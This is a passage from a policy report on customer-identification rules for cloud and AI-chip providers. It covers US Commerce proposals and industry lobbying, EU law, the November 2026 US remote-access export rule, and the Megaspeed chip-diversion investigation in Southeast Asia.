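A fixed cost weighs more heavily on small companies even if everyone follows the same rule. For example, a hypothetical American provider with annual sales of $10 million might spend $1 million, or 10% of its sales, on an identity system. A provider with sales of $10 billion might need a more elaborate system costing $20 million, which is 0.2% of its sales.

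| Illustrative figures | Small provider | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Cost of the identity system | $1 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of one year's sales | 10% | 0.2% |
| Price increase needed to recover it over five years, on a $100 monthly bill | $2.00 | $0.04 |

The large provider spends 20 times as much, but that spending is only one-fiftieth as large a share of its sales. A $2 increase in the smaller provider's price may be enough to make a customer switch, particularly when the large provider hardly has to raise its own.

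The proposal would have softened this effect somewhat. American resellers could adopt their provider's program, and Commerce allowed smaller companies to run simpler ones. A small host could also pay an outside firm for each check, which would turn part of the fixed cost into a cost per customer. But Commerce refused to exempt small providers altogether, because attackers could then have moved to them.

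AWS and Microsoft could therefore have gained an advantage over small American rivals, yet both objected to the rule. Foreign competition probably explains much of their opposition, because the rule could have helped their strongest rivals while hurting their weakest. It would have put no such burden on Alibaba or a European cloud company, and AWS said openly that it feared losing customers to foreign providers.

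### Microsoft's earlier call for customer checks

Microsoft had called for KYC a year before it filed its objections. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published in May 2023, it cited banks' KYC rules as a precedent and proposed that developers of the most powerful AI models should know which cloud their models ran on. It also proposed that, for sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer should know who that customer was. Microsoft wanted governments to license the data centers used for the most capable models.

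The two positions are compatible. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint was about a small number of powerful AI systems, whereas Commerce wanted to identify every foreigner who rented a server. Microsoft had already opposed that broader idea in 2021. The blueprint would have imposed costs on Microsoft, but a company that already runs secure data centers and employs many lawyers could get a license more easily than a new competitor.

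Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made a more detailed proposal in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require cloud companies to identify customers who used enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI, keep records on them and report those that posed a high risk. The government would set the threshold with industry's help and adjust it over time, so that the scheme wouldn't affect ordinary customers. Egan and Heim saw this as a way to close a gap in export controls, since a provider can suspend access to a rented chip at any time but can't take back one it has shipped.

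Egan and Heim's paper appeared ten days before Executive Order 14110, so it can hardly have been the source of the order's text, which officials must have been drafting for months. Similar ideas were circulating in Washington by then. Unlike the paper, the order required cloud reports only on foreign customers. Commerce then added these reports to a much broader identity rule inherited from 2021, and the result was less selective than either Microsoft or Egan and Heim had proposed.

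### How much the companies changed the rule

A company can get what it asked for because it persuaded the government, because the government already agreed, or because the government never finished its work. The record usually shows which of these happened.

| Request | Outcome | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Don't require national identification numbers | Met in the 2024 text | Influence: Commerce cited public feedback |
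| Leave out foreign subsidiaries | Met in the 2024 text, with the reseller question open | Influence: Commerce adopted the commenters' reading of the order |
| Let providers fit their checks to the risk | Largely met, above a fixed minimum | Mostly agreement: the 2021 order already told Commerce to avoid undue burdens |
| Exempt providers that deter abuse | Included, but Commerce could revoke it | Agreement: the 2021 order already allowed it |
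| Define IaaS narrowly | Mostly refused in the 2024 text | Other commenters wanted a broad definition |
| Separate the AI reports and limit them to certain countries | Never decided | Trump revoked the order behind the reports |
| Drop the identity checks | Refused in 2024, but the checks never took effect | Delay, for reasons Commerce has not explained |

The companies' clearest success was the removal of identification numbers from the government's list. The order had included them, but the Chamber objected and Commerce left them out, saying public feedback had convinced it that checking them would be too burdensome and wasn't needed to verify identity. This brought the list closer to the companies' own sign-up forms. The rest of the list, including e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and payment details, came from the order.

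The cloud companies also failed to stop Commerce from adding beneficial owners to the proposed identification requirements. The Coalition said providers rarely, if ever, asked customers about their beneficial owners. AWS, Microsoft and Google have not voluntarily adopted the requirement in the almost three years since the proposal.

The cloud companies had limited influence over the definition of IaaS because another industry was lobbying against them. According to the Coalition, the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios and pursues pirate websites, wanted the rule to cover web hosting, domain-name registration and content delivery networks. Commerce included content delivery networks but left out domain-name registration, so neither side got everything it wanted.

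Many of the companies asked for the rule to be stopped, but without internal documents we can't tell how much their opposition contributed to that result. Nearly 500 comments and a threat of lawsuits may well have slowed Commerce down. But nine months after the filings, a new president took office and revoked Executive Order 14110, and Commerce may simply have preferred to work on AI chips.

India kept its customer-identification rule in 2022 despite similar objections from BSA, so the companies' arguments alone can't explain why the United States still has no such rule.

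### The European Union's choice

The EU addressed a similar question in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online services, which requires online marketplaces to know the businesses that sell to consumers through them. A marketplace must collect a trader's name, address, telephone number, e-mail address, payment account details, any company registration number, and a copy of an identity document or an electronic identification. It must also make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable. Small marketplaces are generally exempt.

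Rights holders and brand owners campaigned to extend this duty to business customers of hosting companies, domain-name sellers and other internet services. They argued that people who sold counterfeits or ran pirate sites could otherwise rent a server under a false name. Associations of hosting companies and internet providers opposed the extension, arguing that an infrastructure company is far removed from what its customers sell. The EU limited the duty to marketplaces. A separate cybersecurity law of the same year, known as NIS2, requires verification of people who register domain names. Neither law requires cloud companies to check the identity of everyone who rents a server.

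Rights holders have continued to ask for a broader duty, but the European Commission did not include one in the changes to EU digital law it proposed in November 2025. A trader therefore has to provide an identity document to sell shoes on Amazon's German marketplace but can rent a server from AWS in Frankfurt with a payment card and a phone verification code.

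## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

Since November 19, 2026, data centers outside the United States have needed an American license to give Chinese companies remote access to more than a few hundred advanced AI chips. The 2024 proposal on customer identification would have covered almost anyone abroad who rented a server from an American provider or its resellers. The new rule covers far fewer customers but far more providers. It applies to a Malaysian data-center operator as well as AWS, because the US government controls the export of the chips both use.

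The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The bureau relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual comment period, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), contains two main license requirements. This report calls them the customer control, which depends on who uses the computing power, and the country control, which depends on where the chips go.

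### The customer control

A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are destined for a data center that will give certain customers a "significant volume" of computing power. These customers are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of more than 20 arms-embargoed countries. The list includes China (which here includes Hong Kong), Iran and North Korea.

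The text of the rule applies the control to data centers "wherever located," although Johnson describes it as covering data centers in the embargoed countries themselves. The control therefore covers a Frankfurt data center that rents enough chips to a Chinese carmaker's German subsidiary. Renting to a start-up that a Chinese citizen founded and owns in Frankfurt isn't covered, because the start-up has its headquarters in Germany and has no parent company.

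Under US export law, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and it can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. So companies that sell chips to data centers, including Nvidia and the firms that build servers around its chips, have good reason to ask who the data centers' customers are.

The control continues to apply after the chips are sold. Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the rule covers a later change of use even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original purchase. Suppose a Thai operator buys 1,000 chips to serve a local bank, loses the bank as a customer, and then offers a Chinese AI company remote access to the chips. The operator needs a license even though the chips stay in the same building.

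An operator also cannot avoid the customer control by buying foreign-made servers. Foreign products normally fall outside US export controls if American parts make up a small enough share of their value, but the bureau removed that exemption for this control.

A license application doesn't start with a presumption of refusal. The bureau decides case by case.

### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power that US export controls use. A chip's TPP is its maximum number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 2,400 A100s.

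| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips that reach 12 million TPP | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | about 2,400 | about 300 |
| H100 (2022) | about 15,800 | about 760 | about 95 |
| B200 (2024) | about 36,000 | about 330 | about 42 |

Most of the Chinese purchases that Reuters found in 2024 would be far below this level. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on its account, enough to rent one H100 for a little over a year at an illustrative price of $3 an hour. Renting 760 H100s for a year would cost about $20 million. Only the largest request Reuters found, for 500 servers with eight A100s each, would clearly exceed the threshold, at nearly 20 million TPP.

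A customer can do substantial work below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same TPP. On 750 such chips, which would not require a license, the same job would take about five months instead of two. The rule would have slowed a project of that size rather than stopped it, though the most advanced models of 2026 need far more computing power.

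### Whose chips count toward the total

The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among them.

Under this definition, the data centers within one AWS region almost certainly count as linked because they are so closely connected, but it is less clear whether two regions do. If a Chinese-owned company rents 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in Malaysia, each region supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they supply 12.7 million. AWS keeps its regions largely independent so that a failure in one doesn't spread, but its own network connects them and customers can copy data between them. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves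 listed-country customers.

An even bigger question is whether a data center must add up the chips of different customers. The rule's introduction refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in others to "companies." Suppose 100 unrelated Chinese-owned companies each rent one eight-chip H100 server in Singapore. Each company is far below the threshold, but together they use 800 chips and exceed it.

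If each customer's chips are counted separately, a cloud company needs to investigate only customers who want hundreds of chips, and they already have to ask for a higher quota. But if all customers' chips are counted together, the company has to know the ultimate parent of even someone who rents a single server. A cautious provider would probably count them together, and so would ask many more customers about their ownership.

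Under either reading, the rule would not apply to a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers. The company would have 2,100 chips in all, but the number rented from each provider would be below the threshold, and the providers might not know about each other's rentals. The company would have trouble combining the chips for one large training run, but it could use them for separate experiments or to serve a finished model to its users.

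### Checks on owners

The bureau requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The 2024 proposal would have required nearly the same checks, and the three cloud companies don't ask for this information in their ordinary sign-up.

The check is broader than the test for a license. If a Chinese investor holds 10 percent of a Singaporean company, the data center's operator should find out about that stake. But the company's ultimate parent isn't Chinese, and the stake alone doesn't trigger the license requirement. The broader check makes sense because a company can hide its real parent behind several small shareholders, but operators will also collect information on investors who turn out not to affect whether a license is required.

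Unlike the sanctions checks in the earlier examples, the customer control depends on where the drug-discovery firm's majority owner is based. If that owner were a company in Shanghai, the firm's offices in São Paulo and Frankfurt would both count as customers with a Chinese parent. Whether they needed a license would then depend on how many chips they used.

The control also covers indirect access, so the requirement still applies when a customer goes through a reseller. AWS's warranty about sanctions lists wouldn't be enough, because most Chinese companies aren't on those lists and can sign it truthfully. An operator needs to ask where customers are headquartered and who their parent companies are, and to get the same information from its resellers. Overseas data centers that serve companies from the listed countries must identify the end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration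 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### Recommendation systems and existing customers

The customer control exempts "commercial recommender systems," such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The bureau says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, whose business depends on recommendations.

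Operators will find it difficult to verify what kind of model a customer is training, because companies can often use the same chips for a recommendation system and a language model. The billing and hardware data that Heim and colleagues discussed might reveal a large training run, but probably not the type of model. Operators may have to rely on the customer's written promise and watch for obvious signs that it is false, as AWS does with its sanctions warranty.

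Data centers that already supplied significant computing power to customers from the listed countries before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions." The wording is unusual because export law deals with goods that move or change hands, and neither happens when a customer stays logged in. The bureau's threat is still effective, since an operator that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers.

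The rule also makes claims about the legality of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. An operator that thought it was using a lawful gap may therefore have to defend its past contracts as well as apply for a license.

### The country control

The country control requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The bureau says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion," meaning someone may send the chips on to a buyer who couldn't legally get them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

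Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the reports are filed. The company that exports or transfers the chips must file them, according to Morrison Foerster. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly.

AWS benefits from the exemption because it has regions in all five countries. It can continue to equip its São Paulo region without a license for each shipment, but a Brazilian data-center company that wants the same chips has to apply for one. The customer control still applies if AWS rents 1,000 H100s in São Paulo to a Chinese AI company.

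### Regions abroad and data centers in the United States

| | Customer control | Country control |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | More than 12 million TPP for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | A shipment of advanced chips to one of the five countries |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommendation systems | Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, with reports |
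| AWS region in São Paulo | Applies | AWS is exempt if the reports are filed |
| AWS region in Frankfurt | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| AWS data centers in Virginia | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The entry for Virginia under the customer control is the least certain. "Wherever located" could include the United States, but the bureau's summary refers to "overseas data centers." The legal terms also favor excluding the United States, because delivering a chip to Virginia is not an export, and in US export law a "transfer (in-country)" takes place within a foreign country. On that reading, a Chinese company that needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s from AWS in Singapore could rent them in Virginia without one.

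This would make some sense, because a court or investigator can reach a data center in Virginia quickly, and smugglers would have to get its chips out of the country before taking them to China. But neither advantage stops a Chinese customer from training a model there remotely. The unfinished 2024 proposal would at least have required identity checks for these customers.

A hyperscaler could also apply the same ownership check in Virginia and Singapore to keep its procedures simple. The additional checks in Virginia would then be voluntary, which would make them an example of de facto harmonization, although the US government wrote the standard for other places.

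### How remote access came under export controls

In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to US export rules. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). AWS likewise holds that its services aren't subject to export controls.

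The November rule narrows the 2009 position by regulating the chips that go to a data center instead of the customer's connection to them. This helps explain why data centers in Virginia may fall outside the rule, and why the bureau had to threaten operators with the loss of future chips.

The government had tried several other approaches since early 2025. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The rule also extended an existing authorization for trusted data centers. A company from the United States or a close ally could apply to become a "universal validated end user" and then install chips in most countries under a single authorization. An American company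 with this status would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the closest allies.

The plan would have given the largest cloud companies a formal role in export policy. The US government would have approved AWS once, with conditions, and AWS would have run its data centers in dozens of countries to one government-approved standard. Most of the requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, according to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The Trump administration announced that month it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

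In January 2026 the bureau made customer checks a condition for selling some chips to China itself. The policy covered chips below 21,000 TPP with limited memory bandwidth, including Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters had to verify that KYC procedures were in place and give the bureau lists of intended remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The November rule made customer checks a general duty for data centers with American chips, rather than a condition of particular sales.

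The January policy also kept a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned users outside China, whose purchases have required a license since 2023. The bureau reviews applications under the customer control case by case, so a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia may now find it easier to rent many chips than to buy them.

Congress was meanwhile considering a more direct solution. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in 2025 by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, would extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The Senate has not passed it. The law would give Commerce a firmer basis for controlling the service as well as the chip, which might settle the question about Virginia. In March 2026 the administration withdrew another draft rule on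 chip exports, so remote access stayed largely unregulated until November.

### Who shaped the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The title uses the administration's name for AI. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," according to Stan.

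The statement came during a dispute within the administration over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting exports to the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also resigned that week after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. ABC News reports that President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. Commerce may have wanted to make clear that others were responsible for the details.

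The press release may understate Commerce's role. Shortly before the announcement, The Information reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that the department was finishing the rule, citing two people familiar with the process. It added that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. The dispute over Megaspeed helps explain the timing, but work on the rule had probably begun well before the dispute.

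The cloud companies' role in the November rule is harder to determine because the bureau did not take public comments before issuing it, so there is no file of written requests like the one for the 2024 proposal. Comments on the rule are due by January 19, 2027, and can influence only later changes.

The companies' record on the AI Diffusion Rule is clearer. Oracle attacked the rule before it was published. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly asked the Trump administration to drop the limits on countries outside the closest allies, arguing that they would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers, but he supported the rule's security standards for data centers. The administration abandoned the entire rule three months later. Other companies and allied governments had also protested, so little of the decision can be attributed to Microsoft.

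The exemption from the country control helps the hyperscalers most, giving AWS, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local competitors in five growing markets. That advantage does not show that they asked for the exemption, and the government had its own reasons for it. The government can fine an American parent company or cut off the company's chip supply much more easily than it can supervise a local firm in Thailand. Worldwide use of American technology is also a stated goal in the press release, and the Diffusion Rule had already favored companies from the United States and its allies.

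The hyperscalers benefit less from the customer control. It applies to their regions abroad just as it applies to those of local operators, and they could lose some of their largest Chinese customers because of it. If they had written the whole rule for their own benefit, they would presumably have exempted themselves from both parts.

### Company policy and control over chips

Like the harmonization that Bradford's theory predicts, the rule spreads customer checks across borders without a treaty, but it does so through a different mechanism. The customer control applies in São Paulo because AWS uses chips that the US government regulates, and it would apply equally if AWS had no screening policy. AWS's sanctions warranty, by contrast, applies there because AWS put it in its contract.

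If AWS removed the warranty from its contracts, a Brazilian company whose owner is sanctioned only by the EU could become a customer. A Chinese AI company that wanted 1,000 H100s in São Paulo would still need someone to obtain a license.

An applicant whom AWS rejects under its own policy can go to a local data center operator that asks fewer questions. Under the customer control, a local operator with Nvidia chips needs the same license as AWS, so switching doesn't help the customer unless the new provider breaks the law or uses chips that the United States doesn't control. But compliance with the customer control is harder to monitor, because the bureau has to find out what a company in Thailand or Indonesia is doing with its servers, while AWS can see what is happening in its own regions.

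To make up for this, the bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system. A country might respond by requiring its data centers to check who owns their customers. Its law would then resemble the American one, as in Bradford's de jure effect, but the cause would be pressure from Washington rather than lobbying by exporters.

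The country control may also extend company policy to more customers. If AWS can equip its Malaysian region without a license while local operators wait for one, some Malaysian customers will move to AWS for the chips. They will then have to accept its warranty about American and European sanctions lists, which no Malaysian law requires.

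## Local data-center operators in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates

When a company rents servers from AWS in Singapore, AWS runs the machines, sells the service and knows who holds the account. Elsewhere in the region, one company often owns the building, another owns the chips inside it and a third sells computing time on them. Each has a different customer, so each may run a know-your-customer (KYC) check on a different party. None of them has to follow the screening policy of AWS, Microsoft or Google.

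### Landlords, chip owners and sellers

A cloud company can build its own data center or rent space in someone else's, which is called colocation. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that self-built data centers make up 16 percent of capacity in Southeast Asia, compared with 48 percent in the United States. The other 84 percent in Southeast Asia is colocation space, whose owners include American private-equity firms, regional conglomerates and companies with ties to China.

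Hyperscalers also rent colocation space, so the low figure doesn't mean they are absent. If AWS puts its own servers in a rented hall, its customers accept the same contract as they would in a building AWS owns, so the building operator's name doesn't reliably show whose screening policy applies inside.

Suppose a Malaysian landlord leases a data-center hall to a Singaporean company that owns AI chips. The chip owner rents all of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company, which sells time on them to the public. The landlord probably knows its tenant well, since the lease runs for years and the tenant may have to provide a bank guarantee. The landlord can see how much electricity the tenant uses and who enters the building, but not who logs in. The chip owner knows it has one large customer with a Chinese parent. Only the cloud company has a list of the people and businesses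 that use the chips.

All three could check their customers honestly and get different results. The landlord would report a Singaporean customer, the chip owner a Chinese one, and the cloud company perhaps thousands of customers from many countries.

This makes it harder to decide who is responsible under the US license rule. If an existing data center starts providing a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license from its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer. In the Malaysian example, that could be the landlord or the chip owner. Landlords will probably respond by making tenants promise not to serve such customers without a license. As with AWS's sanctions warranty, landlords wouldn't learn from that promise who was using the chips.

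Banks also have a reason to ask about tenants, because a landlord whose main tenant loses access to new chips may struggle to repay its loans. Banks have provided much of the $48 billion in syndicated loans for the region's data centers since 2023. Southeast Asian banks are the largest known group of lenders, with 31 percent of these loans, according to Garcia Herrero. Chinese banks have 12 percent.

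### How much of the capacity is linked to China

No public data show how much of the region's capacity serves Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, based on the owners and tenants she could identify. Her upper bound, if every unknown tenant is Chinese, is 63 percent. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share linked to China is above 45 percent.

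The upper bound is surely too high, since some of the unknown tenants must come from elsewhere. The gap between the two estimates suggests that an outside economist can't identify the tenants of nearly a third of the capacity.

A Chinese-owned data center can house American tenants, and vice versa. Garcia Herrero counts Bridge Data Centres among the operators linked to China, mainly because of its business with ByteDance, although the American investment firm Bain Capital has owned it. Her figures also cover data centers in general, so they do not measure shares of the region's AI chips.

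The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026, as Garcia Herrero reports, and could reach 32 percent in 2027. (The match with her base case is a coincidence.) About two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia, so the 2026 estimate implies that the region supplies roughly 15 percent of all the computing power China uses. The projection for 2027 looks doubtful now that large rentals need an American license.

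### What Megaspeed bought and for whom

Megaspeed, the company at the center of the dispute between Treasury and Commerce, rents out Nvidia chips from data centers in several countries. According to Tom's Hardware, it began in 2023, after the Chinese gaming and cloud firm 7Road set up an entity in Singapore. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, count seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.

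By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath Online. More than half were from the newer Blackwell series. If each Blackwell chip is counted as a little over two H100s, Megaspeed's purchases came to around 1 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Reuters later obtained internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The approvals total $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. This total is not Megaspeed's revenue. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and that Reuters could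 not confirm which deals went through.

The records name a company for every role except the last.

| Role | Company | Example from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | YTL DC South (Malaysia) | $897 million for 96 megawatts of capacity over seven years |
| Server supplier | Aivres Systems (California) | $547 million for 2,248 servers with H200 chips |
| Buyer of the servers | Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary | The same order |
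| Customer for computing power | Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary | $445 million agreement for 2,248 "computing modules" |
| User of the chips | Not identified | None |

The number 2,248 appears in both the order to Aivres and the agreement with Apex, which suggests that Megaspeed bought those servers for Alibaba. Another pair of entries also matches. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 modules with Nvidia's GB300 chips for $804 million. A supplementary agreement, listed among the Alibaba deals at $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is exactly 180 petaflops per module, the speed of one rack of 72 GB300 chips on 16-bit numbers. The capacity in that agreement alone would be about 60 times the threshold above which the US now requires a license.

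Alibaba may also have paid for much of the hardware in advance. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, or about $3.45 million per unit. Megaspeed's GB300 modules cost about $3.8 million each, including additional components. If the systems were similar, Apex's deposits would have covered about 90% of the price. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes corporate records showing that Speedmatrix's computer equipment also served as security in a financial agreement with Apex.

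On this evidence, a landlord or supplier running an ordinary KYC check would not have found Alibaba among Megaspeed's shareholders, even though Alibaba seems to have financed the chips, rented them and held a claim on the equipment. At the time, selling the chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad required a license, but renting them to one generally didn't. How much of the risk Alibaba carried might therefore matter to a lawyer deciding whether it had rented the chips or, in effect, bought them.

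### What officials suspect and what Megaspeed answers

American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) quotes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

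On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List. It will refuse licenses to supply them by default. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce doesn't claim in the notice that any diversion took place. The internal records don't show chips reaching China either.

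Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which the company said that US officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and found no evidence of violations. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed hired an American law firm in November 2026 to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance with export controls. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that its listing is a mistake.

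A census of the chips could largely answer the smuggling allegation, since a chip still in a rack in Malaysia has not gone to China. But it can't show who has been using the chip over the internet. For that, investigators would need access logs and customer records from Megaspeed and perhaps Alibaba.

Nvidia's refusal to sell may not have been enough. Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules in July 2025, the month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list. The order went through Aivres, a server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List since 2023. Reuters couldn't confirm that the modules arrived. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia said it was completing its checks on Aivres and didn't plan to sell to it. A chip maker that screens only its direct buyers has much the same problem as AWS has with resellers.

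One landlord, Bain Capital's data-center business, removed Megaspeed as a tenant after the smuggling allegations, Tom's Hardware reports. The removal could be expensive for Megaspeed, which would need another hall with enough power and cooling, but the records list several other landlords in Malaysia. Because the removal followed public allegations, it is weak evidence of how carefully landlords check tenants before they sign.

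### What smaller AI clouds publish about screening

Many smaller firms rent out AI chips, and most publish less about their customer checks than the hyperscalers do. Megaspeed says its controls are built to comply with all laws, including American ones (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). An outsider can't tell from this statement whether Megaspeed asks customers to name their ultimate parent company, or what it does with the answer.

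The checks that other firms describe often concern payment. RunPod, an American company that rents AI chips by the hour, has let customers pay by card or in cryptocurrency. In its documentation, it has advised those paying in cryptocurrency to open an account with the exchange Crypto.com and pass any KYC checks there. RunPod thus relies on an exchange to check these customers, as AWS relies on a card issuer.

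Vast.ai runs a marketplace where owners of machines rent them to strangers. It marks some suppliers as trusted data centers, which helps customers who are worried about handing their data to an unknown computer. The label doesn't help owners find out who is renting their machines.

Larger firms in this group may need less formal screening because they have few customers. CoreWeave, an American AI cloud company, earned 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, a customer it could easily identify. But Microsoft rents such capacity to others, so again only companies further along the chain knew who was using the chips.

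E2E Networks, which has to follow India's rules, is more specific about the documents it wants than any of these firms. Where no law requires documents, smaller providers have even less reason than the hyperscalers to ask for them, because they compete partly on speed and price, and a customer who doesn't want to provide them can rent the same Nvidia chip from another provider.

The drug-discovery firm with the sanctioned owner would benefit from this. Malaysia, like Brazil, enforces only UN sanctions, so Malaysian law wouldn't stop a local operator from renting the firm a few servers. The operator might still refuse because it feared US penalties or trouble with a bank that handles its dollar payments. But an operator that asks only for a valid card may never learn about the owner.

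### How Singapore and Malaysia have responded

According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but companies should take them into account and must not evade them "through fraud or dishonest practices."

Under that policy, lying to a supplier can be a crime even if the export itself is legal in Singapore. In February 2025, the police began investigating several server buyers, including Megaspeed. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the buyers had then sent them somewhere other than the declared destination. By July 2026, prosecutors had charged four people and four companies with offenses including fraud over server purchases, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Three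 of the companies belong to the Aperia group, which includes a cloud firm (Singapore Police Force, 2026). Megaspeed is not among the companies charged, but it is still under investigation.

The threat of fraud charges gives private KYC checks more force. If an American server maker asks a Singaporean buyer who will use the machines, the buyer now risks prosecution as well as the loss of the contract if it lies. But this works only if the seller asks, and a buyer who truthfully says it will rent the servers to a Chinese company has not committed fraud.

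The police had trouble getting facts even with legal powers that no cloud company has. They concluded that Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, had knowingly given them inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. They found too little evidence to charge her over the suspected false declarations, gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. The ministry also complained that Supermicro, an American server maker, had given only limited cooperation and that US authorities had helped little despite repeated requests. If a government can't easily find out who controls a company or where its servers went, a data-center operator is unlikely to learn much more from a questionnaire.

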